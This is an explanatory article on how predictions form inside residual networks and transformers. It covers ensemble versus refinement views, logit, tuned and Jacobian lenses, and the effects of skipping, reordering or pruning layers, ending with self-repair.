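A more direct test is to measure the classifier's accuracy after each block. In the last stage of all four networks, accuracy rose very gradually with each block. Jastrzębski and colleagues then examined which images the last five blocks of the 110-layer network corrected. They expected these to be borderline images, for which a change in probability of less than 10 percentage points would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The next block did correct a substantial share of these borderline images.

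However, a test set of 10,000 contained only 51 of them on average, so correcting them all would raise accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. Refinement at this depth changes very few answers, and the loss on test images even increased after the last block.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the first few blocks of a residual network tend to learn new representations and the later ones refine them. Greff and colleagues, by contrast, argue that new representations form at the boundaries between stages. The 10-block network has no such boundaries, yet its first block made a drastic change, so vector size alone does not determine where a network stops learning new representations and starts refining them.

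These results count against the idea that every late block computes a new representation, but they don't distinguish refinement from the ensemble view. Suppose each block independently adds a point or two to the score for the correct class, without responding to errors left by earlier blocks. Every update would still lower the loss and have a negative cosine with the gradient, accuracy would rise gradually, and borderline images would change class first.

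### Residual networks as boosting

Boosting is an older method of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one. It adds them one at a time and trains each with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. The result is an ensemble in which later members correct the mistakes of earlier ones, so boosting combines elements of the ensemble and refinement views.

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, write a residual network as a sum of contributions from its blocks. They attach a simple classifier to the residual stream before and after each block, and define the block's contribution as the score after the block minus the score before it, with each score multiplied by a constant. When the contributions are added, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the network's final output multiplied by a constant.

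This cancellation would work for any sequence of scores, including those of a plain network, so it isn't specific to residual networks. The theory's substantive assumption is that each score agrees slightly better with the correct labels than the one before. If every block achieves this, the training error shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. Huang and colleagues also devised a method that trains the blocks one after another to meet this condition. Their method shows that one can build a residual network by boosting, but ordinary training adjusts all blocks together and may not reach the same solution.

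Once trained, the members of an ordinary boosted ensemble can run in parallel because they all read the original input. A residual block reads the stream, which contains the output of its predecessors, so each added block lengthens the chain of sequential computation. *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception* (2018) also points out that gradient boosting usually updates the predictor itself, whereas residual layers update the features that the predictor reads.

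### Residual networks as differential equations

A differential equation, dh/ds = f(h, s), describes how a quantity h changes continuously as s runs from 0 to 1. The simplest way to solve one on a computer is Euler's method, which divides this range into n small steps:

h(s + 1/n) = h(s) + (1/n)·f(h(s), s)

This has the form of a residual network with n blocks, in which every update is divided by n. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) credits the idea to Haber and Ruthotto and to Chen and colleagues. If trained networks behaved this way, refinement would be smooth. Neighbouring blocks would do almost the same thing, and adding blocks would only make the network follow the same curve more closely.

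The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example in which each of n blocks adds θ²/n to the stream, with the weight θ alternating between 1 and −1. Since θ² is always 1, the blocks add a total of 1. A differential equation that moves θ steadily back and forth between 1 and −1 adds only 1/3, because θ also takes the values in between and θ² averages 1/3. The gap of 2/3 remains however many blocks there are. It can close only if the blocks change smoothly with depth.

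Trained weights often don't meet the assumptions of the standard differential equation. Cohen and colleagues trained residual networks with up to about 10,000 layers on small problems. With a smooth activation function, the weights varied smoothly with depth, but they shrank with the number of layers in a way the equation does not assume. With the more common ReLU, the weights also contained a large random component that jumped from layer to layer. A differential equation with random noise described these networks better.

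On CIFAR-10, weights that varied smoothly across depth went with lower accuracy. In *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a smooth activation function from two kinds of initialization. When all blocks started with the same weights, the trained weights stayed smooth across depth and test accuracy was 79.9%. When each block started with its own random weights, the trained weights were not smooth and accuracy was 85.7%. Networks with ReLU reached about 88%, and their weights were not smooth from either initialization. Marion and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, but the accuracy gap is large.

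Smooth weights and a smooth path for the stream are different things, however. *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that in residual networks that generalize well, the successive vectors for a given input are equally spaced along a straight line. Neighbouring updates therefore point the same way, as they would on a smooth curve. The equal spacing fits less well with refinement in which each block closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, because the steps would get shorter. A series of agreeing votes could produce equal steps.

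In the Pythia language models, however, Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between the updates of neighbouring layers, which is evidence against a smooth curve. They also trained small residual networks, of 6 to 48 blocks, to imitate a network of 128 blocks. When all blocks of the larger network shared the same weights, so that its stream changed smoothly, the depth-dependent part of the loss eventually fell as 1/depth³. When the blocks had independent weights, it fell as 1/depth. In language models, the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to 1 than to 3.

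The exponent alone would not show whether a network averages or changes smoothly, because an incompletely trained network could resemble an averaging one. Small networks trained to imitate the smoothly changing network had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed there longer when the predictions they had to imitate were sharply peaked. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is better evidence against smooth change, though not against refinement in general.

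### Where the predictions differ

The ensemble and refinement views differ mainly in their predictions for the blocks that remain undamaged:

| Test | Ensemble view | Refinement view |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a block | Small loss; later updates stay nearly the same | Small loss; later updates make up part of the gap |
| Reorder blocks within a stage | Small loss; a block adds nearly the same update in any position | Small to moderate loss; larger if blocks rely on a particular order of corrections |
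| Share weights between blocks | Clear loss, because copies of one block make the same errors and averaging no longer removes them | Little loss among later blocks, which perform similar corrections |
| Disturb the stream at an early block | Later updates hardly change, so the disturbance reaches the end at full size | Later updates oppose the disturbance, so it shrinks |

Accuracy after deletion or reordering, which Veit and colleagues measured, therefore cannot distinguish between the two views. Weight sharing looks like a more promising test, but a failure is hard to interpret. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that naive sharing hurt performance, and they attributed this partly to activations that exploded when the same block ran repeatedly. This training problem could occur even if the unshared blocks were refining an estimate.

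The clearest test is to add a small disturbance e to the stream and record how a later block's update changes, f(y + e) − f(y). A change near zero supports the ensemble view. A change that points against e supports refinement, because the block is removing part of the disturbance. If the change is large but points in an unrelated direction, the block is using e to compute something new, as in the representation view.

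How fast the disturbance shrinks also affects how much the early blocks influence the final answer. In the highway formula, each block multiplies an inherited error by 1 − T, provided the error does not affect the candidate H. With T = 0.2, about 11% of the error remains after ten blocks. A network that refines this way still runs its blocks in sequence, but its final answer depends only weakly on the early blocks' contributions.

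## How does a language model's prediction form from layer to layer?

Jastrzębski and colleagues could attach their image classifier only to the last stage of a network, because the vectors in earlier stages differed in size. A transformer's residual stream keeps the same size throughout, so the model's output layer can be applied to it at any depth. Applying the output layer early gives a provisional prediction of the next token, and comparing these predictions across layers shows how the final one forms. Researchers disagree about how much these predictions reveal about the model's intermediate computations.

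### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model and record the stream hₗ of one token after layer l.
2. Apply the normalization that normally follows the last layer.
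3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax.

Steps 2 and 3 give the formula LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ)·W. Since the final stream is hₗ plus the updates of all later layers, the result is the prediction the model would make if those updates were zero.

Suppose a model has to choose between "cat", "dog" and "car". We leave out the normalization for now. All three logits start at 0, and three layers in turn add (1, 0.5, 0), (1, −0.5, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so after layer 1 the probability of "cat" is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰·⁵ + e⁰) = 2.72/5.37, or 50.6%. The last column gives the KL divergence of each prediction from the final one.

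| After | Logits | cat | dog | car | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.33 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.76 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.19 |
| Layer 3 | (4, 0, 0) | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 |

We can't distinguish refinement from voting by applying the logit lens to an intact model. The numbers here look like refinement because "cat" takes the lead early, layer 2 removes the support that layer 1 added for "dog", and the divergence shrinks at every step. But three independent votes could produce exactly the same numbers. To distinguish the two, we would have to delete layer 1 and see whether layer 2 still subtracts 0.5 from "dog".

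Normalization would change the example. Suppose the three logits are also the entries of the stream, and Norm divides them by their root mean square. Both (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) then become (1.73, 0, 0), so "cat" has a probability of 73.9% after both layer 2 and layer 3. Layer 3 makes the stream longer without changing its direction, and normalization removes the extra length. A real stream has thousands of entries, and an update unrelated to these three words can still lengthen it and so shrink all three logits. With normalization, the effects of separate updates on the logits no longer simply add.

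### Why the logit lens misreads some models

Under the logit lens, GPT-2's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, however, the top prediction at more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read, which is rarely a plausible continuation. They also found that, on a sample text, the lens produced no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

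The lens itself may be at fault, because it relies on two assumptions that can fail. It sets all later updates to zero, which is harmless only if they average about zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, the output matrix may depend on that vector, which the lens omits. The lens also assumes that every layer represents a feature in the same direction as the last layer does. In Pythia 12B, the way the residual stream varies across inputs changes gradually with depth, and layer 4 introduces two entries whose variance dominates the rest.

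Greff and colleagues required refined estimates to be unbiased, meaning that their errors average out over many inputs. Belrose and colleagues tested a similar condition for next-token predictions. They averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text and measured the KL divergence between the averages at an intermediate layer and those at the last layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence with the logit lens was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

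### The tuned lens

To correct both problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a "translator" for each layer, consisting of a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector stands in for whatever the later layers add on average. The matrix converts the stream from the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimize

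E[KL(final prediction ‖ tuned lens prediction at layer l)]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. The target is the model's own output, not the token that actually comes next, so the translator has no incentive to learn facts about the text that the model's output doesn't reflect.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's throughout and tended to fall smoothly with depth. A translator trained for one layer also worked on nearby layers with a modest increase in error. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to use similar representations, as we would expect if they update the same estimate.

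However, the low bias comes partly from training the lens. Training adjusts the vector bₗ, which can shift the average prediction at a layer towards the final average. The tuned lens can therefore pass a test like that of Greff and colleagues at a layer where the model itself has no unbiased estimate.

A translator that could extract nothing useful from the stream would do best by giving the model's average prediction for every input, which favours common tokens. The early preference for common tokens that Gupta and colleagues describe as guessing could therefore come from a trained lens as well as from the model.

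### Updates as votes for words

We can instead apply the output matrix to a single update. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) does this for the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, in which the vectors vᵢ are fixed after training and the weights mᵢ depend on the input. If we ignore the final normalization, each term adds an amount to the logit of every token. For example, adding 0.69 to a token's logit doubles its probability relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

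Geva and colleagues took a random sample of these vectors, listed the 30 tokens that each one raises most, and asked graduate students to look for common themes. The list for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 36.7% of the listed tokens fitted a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

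Complete MLP updates were much harder to interpret. Excluding themes such as punctuation and very common words, only 11.8% of their top tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7% in WikiLM fit a theme, no more than for random vectors. A complete update therefore doesn't appear to promote one recognizable idea, even if many of its parts do.

These parts mostly raise the scores of favoured tokens and rarely lower those of rivals. Geva and colleagues found that when the leading candidate in GPT-2 lost its place, the ten largest terms of the update changed its logit by only 0.1 on average; other tokens had overtaken it. When the model's eventual answer took the lead for good, the ten largest terms changed that answer's logit by 1.3 on average. In the last few layers, though, some terms strongly lowered the leading candidate's logit.

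This pattern resembles accumulating votes more than correcting errors. It doesn't rule out correction, though, because raising a better token's logit also lowers a wrong token's probability after the softmax.

The words read from these vectors can predict the vectors' effect on the model's output. Geva and colleagues showed this by picking ten vectors in GPT-2 that favour words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixing their weights at a high value. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

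Belrose and colleagues instead switched off the vectors that favour toxic words. This reduced toxicity in OPT 125M but not significantly in four other small models. So we can't reliably use the words a vector favours to predict the effect of switching it off.

### Do updates point against the loss gradient?

Jastrzębski and colleagues defined refinement by its effect on the loss, and found that updates in image networks point slightly against the loss gradient. Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens of text. At each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time.

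The cosine between an update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient, compared with about 1% in the last block of the 110-layer image network. The alignment was still far stronger than chance. Belrose and colleagues treated the streams of all tokens in a text as one vector with 8.4 million entries. Random vectors with that many entries had a cosine below −0.0006 only 5% of the time, while almost all the real updates had a cosine below that value.

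This is direct evidence that the layers of a transformer tend to lower the loss but, as with the image networks, it doesn't favour refinement over the ensemble view. The result for early layers is also hard to interpret, because the gradient in the derivation comes from feeding the stream straight into the final classifier, as the logit lens does. Early layers may not use the same coordinates as the classifier.

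Later layers can move a prediction closer to the model's final output but further from the correct answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where models suppress the correct answer when counting characters.

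### Reading ahead of the model

Refinement would produce a smooth series of predictions, but a trained lens can also create one. Suppose a model must predict the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. An early layer writes "spider" into the stream, and a later layer uses it to look up "eight". A translator trained on enough text could learn that "spider" in this context usually leads to "eight", and so predict "eight" before the model had looked it up. The lens's perplexity would then fall gradually even if the model found the answer in a single step.

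Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this problem in Claude models. The tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a task requires intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, explains that a lens fitted by regression learns which final states usually follow from the current one, so its output includes results the model has not yet computed.

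An abrupt change is no easier to interpret. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to two models that process speech, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Kimi-Audio's final prediction did not appear among the lens's top three tokens until layer 19, and agreement rose sharply at layer 21. For Qwen2.5-Omni, agreement had already reached 40% in the middle layers. Kimi-Audio may form its prediction later, or its middle layers may use coordinates that the logit lens decodes incorrectly.

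A lens can also miss essential steps in the computation. For example, the marks that induction heads search for need not raise the score of any plausible next token, so adding them may barely change the prediction, but the search fails without them. *PatchLens* (2026) likewise warns that information later layers rely on may never appear among the logit lens's top tokens.

### Testing a lens by intervention

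To test whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affect the lens. They erased each direction by replacing its value with its average, and measured how much the lens's prediction changed. Then they erased the same direction inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model, but some directions affected the model while hardly affecting the lens.

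A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's predictions. The shifts agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on irrelevant correlations, but they don't show when the model computes its answer. In the spider example, erasing "spider" would change both the model's answer and the prediction of a lens that had learned to go from "spider" to "eight". The two would agree even though the model had not yet computed "eight".

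The Anthropic researchers used another method, the Jacobian lens, which they designed to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a tiny change in the stream at layer l would affect the final stream at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix Jₗ, and the lens is

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(Norm(Jₗhₗ)·W)

If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Averaging over unrelated texts shows which outputs a direction generally makes more likely, and a tiny change does not set off the further processing that a regression would capture. Including later tokens also matters because, after "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" for use later in the sentence even though another word is more likely to come next. According to the invited review, versions of the lens restricted to a single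 token were only mildly better than the logit lens in the paper's quantitative comparison.

The choice of lens affects where an intermediate step seems to occur. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compared two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was already the top token at layers 22 to 24.

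### Intermediate results that are not predictions

In one experiment, the Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers it showed the end of "crookedly". "Nine" and "seven" were intermediate results of a separate calculation, not rough guesses at the next token, and they appeared in the order the calculation needs them. The middle layers of this model therefore do more than refine a next-token prediction.

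Interventions suggest that the model uses these intermediate results. According to *J-Space*, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. In a larger test, replacing one concept with another produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

Researchers can also compare exchanges at the same layer to test whether the model has computed its answer by that point. If it has only got as far as "spider", exchanging the animal should work better than exchanging the number. According to the review, exchanging the animal, the intermediate concept, was significantly more effective in Claude's middle layers. This is evidence that the model works through a sequence of steps rather than assembling the answer in parallel from general associations. In a replication on Qwen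 3.6 27B, however, the two exchanges were about equally effective for some prompts.

Even a lens that passes these tests captures only part of what the model uses. In an experiment described in *J-Space*, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the directions that the Jacobian lens reads. Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

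## What happens when a transformer's layers are skipped, reordered or run in parallel?

A lens can show what the residual stream contains after a layer, but not whether later layers depend on it. A more direct test is to remove or reorder layers in a trained model and see what it still gets right. Veit and colleagues did this with image networks in 2016, and others have since done it with transformers. Removing any one of a transformer's middle layers usually has little effect on ordinary text, but losing a single layer can seriously harm performance on arithmetic and long reasoning.

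### The interventions

Suppose three neighbouring layers, A, B and C, receive the stream y. The table shows how the usual interventions affect the two toy networks from the cat example. The voting network's layers add 2, 1 and 2 points, and each of the refining network's layers closes half the gap to a score of 8.

| Intervention | What runs | Voting network | Refining network |
|---|---|---|---|
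| None | A, then B, then C | 5 | 7 |
| Skip a layer | A, then C | 4 | 6 |
| Swap neighbours | B, then A, then C | 5 | 7 |
| Reverse | C, then B, then A | 5 | 7 |
| Copy the middle layer | B, then B, then B | 3 | 7 |
| Run in parallel | A, B and C all read y; the average of their outputs goes on | 1.7 | 4 |
| Looped parallel | The parallel step three times, each time on its own output | 5 | 7 |

Reordering the layers makes no difference to a network that works as an ensemble or to one that works by iterative refinement, so a model that tolerates reordering could be either. Reordering would break a network whose layers build on one another, such as one in which a whisker detector uses the output of an earlier edge detector.

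We can see the same thing in the equation for a swap. If A runs first, the result is y + A(y) + B(y + A(y)). If B runs first, it is y + B(y) + A(y + B(y)). The difference between the two is

[B(y + A(y)) − B(y)] − [A(y + B(y)) − A(y)]

Each bracket is one layer's response to the other's update. A swap is harmless if both responses are zero, as in the voting network, or equal, as in the refining network. Deleting a layer also removes its whole update, so we usually expect deletion to do more harm than a swap.

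### Skipping or swapping single layers

Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, and measured the loss on ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely raised the loss.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They tried deleting each layer and swapping each neighbouring pair, one change at a time, and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. This range evidently excludes changes to the first layer. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

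Deleting or moving the first layer made the models' predictions very uncertain, with probability spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding table. In Pythia, attention and the MLP take the same input in parallel, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token. Without that layer, later layers get input unlike any they received in training.

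The evidence on the last layer is less clear. Swapping the last two layers harmed the Pythia models about as much as disturbing the first layer did, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues also say that removing the last layer breaks the model. That is hard to reconcile with Belrose and colleagues' result, since a broken model should have a much higher loss.

GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia overall. One possible reason is that its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Another is that each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

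### Rearranging the middle layers

Swapping a single pair of layers disturbs a model only slightly. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged whole ranges of middle layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and in BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model for analysing text. They did not retrain Llama for these comparisons, but BERT's standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which gave BERT a chance to adapt.

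They scored Llama on five benchmarks, setting random guessing at 0 and the intact model at 1. From least to most harmful, the interventions ranked as follows:

1. looped parallel, with three passes
2. random order
3. reverse order
4. parallel, with one pass
5. skipping
6. copies of the centre layer

Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers must still be useful when their input comes from the wrong layers. Reversal probably did more harm than shuffling because it puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a random order leaves half of them in the right order on average. Mistral 7B gave similar results. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

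The best number of parallel passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers running in parallel. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input. The toy networks suggest a simpler reason. Each layer's output is the stream plus its own update, so averaging the outputs of ten layers keeps the stream but divides the sum of their updates by ten. Ten passes roughly restore that sum, whether the layers act as an ensemble or as steps of iterative refinement.

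Summing the parallel updates instead of averaging them would distinguish the two toy networks. The voting network would still reach 5, but the refining network would overshoot its target of 8 and reach 12, because each layer would correct the same error.

Copying was by far the most harmful intervention, and Llama's scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. This counts against the simple refinement view that all the middle layers make the same correction. However, the copies also pushed the residual stream away from its usual values, and its variance exploded in the last two layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues had a similar problem when sharing weights in image networks. The test shows that the middle layers aren't interchangeable, but they could still be refining one estimate in different ways. Models trained from the start with shared weights provide a fairer test.

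Performance fell more on mathematics than on most other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it fell steeply when the middle layers were skipped, reversed or run in parallel. In one example, Sun and colleagues ran only three middle layers of Llama 2 in parallel and asked the model for the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right calculations but gave 3 × $42 as $142 and 3 × $16.50 as $50.50.

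Arithmetic gets worse when the layers are reversed, which suggests that some calculations within a single forward pass need their steps in sequence. Running the layers in parallel would not show this on its own, because averaging also shrinks their updates, while reversal does not.

### Removing layers to save computation

Depth pruning makes a model smaller and faster by removing layers it hardly needs. Two early examples for large language models, both from 2024, are ShortGPT by Men and colleagues and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues.

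ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after a layer. Reverse-order pruning removes layers from the end of the model, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers into one.

Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, not how the model uses that change. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth of its length, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is 0.995, so the layer scores only 0.005. Yet that update could contain the digit the model is about to output.

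*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2025) reports that ShortGPT kept up to 85% of the original accuracy after removing 20–30% of the layers, and that later work recovered over 90% with fine-tuning. But most such tests used multiple-choice questions, for which a model only has to score a few given answers, and writing out a solution is much harder for a pruned model.

Wang and colleagues pruned two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and let them write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers.

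They also say Qwen3-8B's AIME score collapses after the loss of a single layer, but their detailed results don't show this. Averaged over the three pruning methods, the model still solved roughly 43–48% of the problems with one layer removed, and it generally kept improving with more reasoning tokens. With two or three layers removed, extra reasoning tokens didn't help much. The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile, and removing almost any one of its layers lowered its AIME score.

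Many of the pruned models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer by ShortGPT's method raised the share of looping answers from 30% to 83% for s1.1-7B and from 10% to 40% for Qwen3-8B. LaCo did not increase looping in Qwen3-8B, even with two fewer layers, so the effect depends on the pruning method as well as the number of layers pruned.

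Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the reasoning. On one AIME problem, the pruned s1.1-7B correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then kept repeating the same statement about 17. After fine-tuning, it no longer looped, but it chose 11 and answered 5 instead of the correct 110.

### Which abilities depend on particular layers?

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to find which abilities pruned models lose. They tested the models on math word problems, programming and summarization. Summarization was mostly unaffected, but removing certain layers sharply lowered the scores for mathematics and programming. These layers differed between models and tasks.

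Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a jump in mismatched brackets in the code it wrote. Another pruned model worked through a problem about chickens correctly until it had to multiply 32 by 6, which it gave as 364 instead of 192.

Near the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely coherent, so repetition or rambling cannot explain these failures. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble on after a valid answer, but its task scores did not drop.

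To test arithmetic separately from written reasoning, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still substantially reduced its accuracy, so pruning had damaged a calculation that takes place within one forward pass.

Shrestha and colleagues repaired only part of the damage by training pruned models on the original models' solutions to GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

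Much longer recovery training may not be enough either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model with half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, still did poorly on the short sums after about 94 billion tokens of further training. This evidence is weaker because the model's developers report better results after additional training stages that the public version did not go through.

### Why average scores hide the damage

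In the tests on the Pile, every token counts equally, and many tokens are easy to predict. If a layer matters for only one token in 50, deleting it leaves 98% of the predictions unchanged, so the layer looks almost useless. But a 200-token solution contains four such tokens on average, and one wrong digit can make the answer wrong. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

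Errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error makes the answer wrong, it completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A small drop in accuracy on single predictions can therefore become a large drop on long problems, even if no layer specializes in reasoning.

A reasoning model can sometimes catch its own errors, which makes this calculation too pessimistic. But pruning can weaken that ability. Wang and colleagues used another language model to count the checks in s1.1-7B's AIME solutions. The count fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per problem after ShortGPT's method removed one layer. Fine-tuning brought it back to 2.3, but accuracy did not recover with it.

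The deletion tests on ordinary text show that most predictions don't need any particular middle layer. They can't show how many layers the hardest predictions need in sequence, because those predictions contribute so little to the average.

### Why can a model do without most single layers?

The simplest explanation, though incomplete, is that most middle layers change the stream very little, so skipping one gives the next layer nearly the same input as before. Many small updates can still add up to a large one, and skipping a range of layers does more harm than shuffling it. The size of an update also doesn't explain why removing one particular layer damages arithmetic or bracket matching so badly.

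Sun and colleagues propose that the middle layers share a representation space, meaning that they encode features in much the same way. This would explain how a layer can use input that normally goes to another. As evidence, they found high cosine similarity between the streams at different middle layers. However, skip connections alone produce much of this similarity, because a later stream is the earlier one plus the updates in between. Even if the sum of those updates is at right angles to the earlier stream and half its length, the cosine is still 0.89. The tolerance to reordering is better evidence for a shared space. But a shared space does not explain why a model can do without a layer's contribution, or why performance drops more on mathematics than on other tasks.

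Lad and colleagues favour the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues, which would explain why layer order matters so little and why performance declines gradually, but not why reversing the middle layers hurts performance on mathematics so much. It also does not fit the cases in which later layers clearly respond to a missing one.

### Later layers can make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this response, called self-repair, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own update adds to the logit of the model's top answer, as measured with the logit lens. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt,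 including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct one for most prompts and layers, even though removing a layer could also deprive later layers of input they need. If a layer adds 3 points to the answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, changes in later layers must have made up the other 2. This compensation is the negative bracket from the three-layer example, and we would expect it from refinement.

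"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which removing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the right answer. The paper names this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. The model's developers had not used dropout or skipped layers in training, so self-repair can develop even when no parts are removed during training.

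Some of the repair happens without any layer changing its output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) trace part of this to the final normalization. Suppose the final stream has length 10, and we remove an update of length 4 that is at right angles to the rest. The remaining stream has length √(100 − 16) = 9.2. Normalization rescales it to the standard length, so every other contribution to the logits grows by about 9%.

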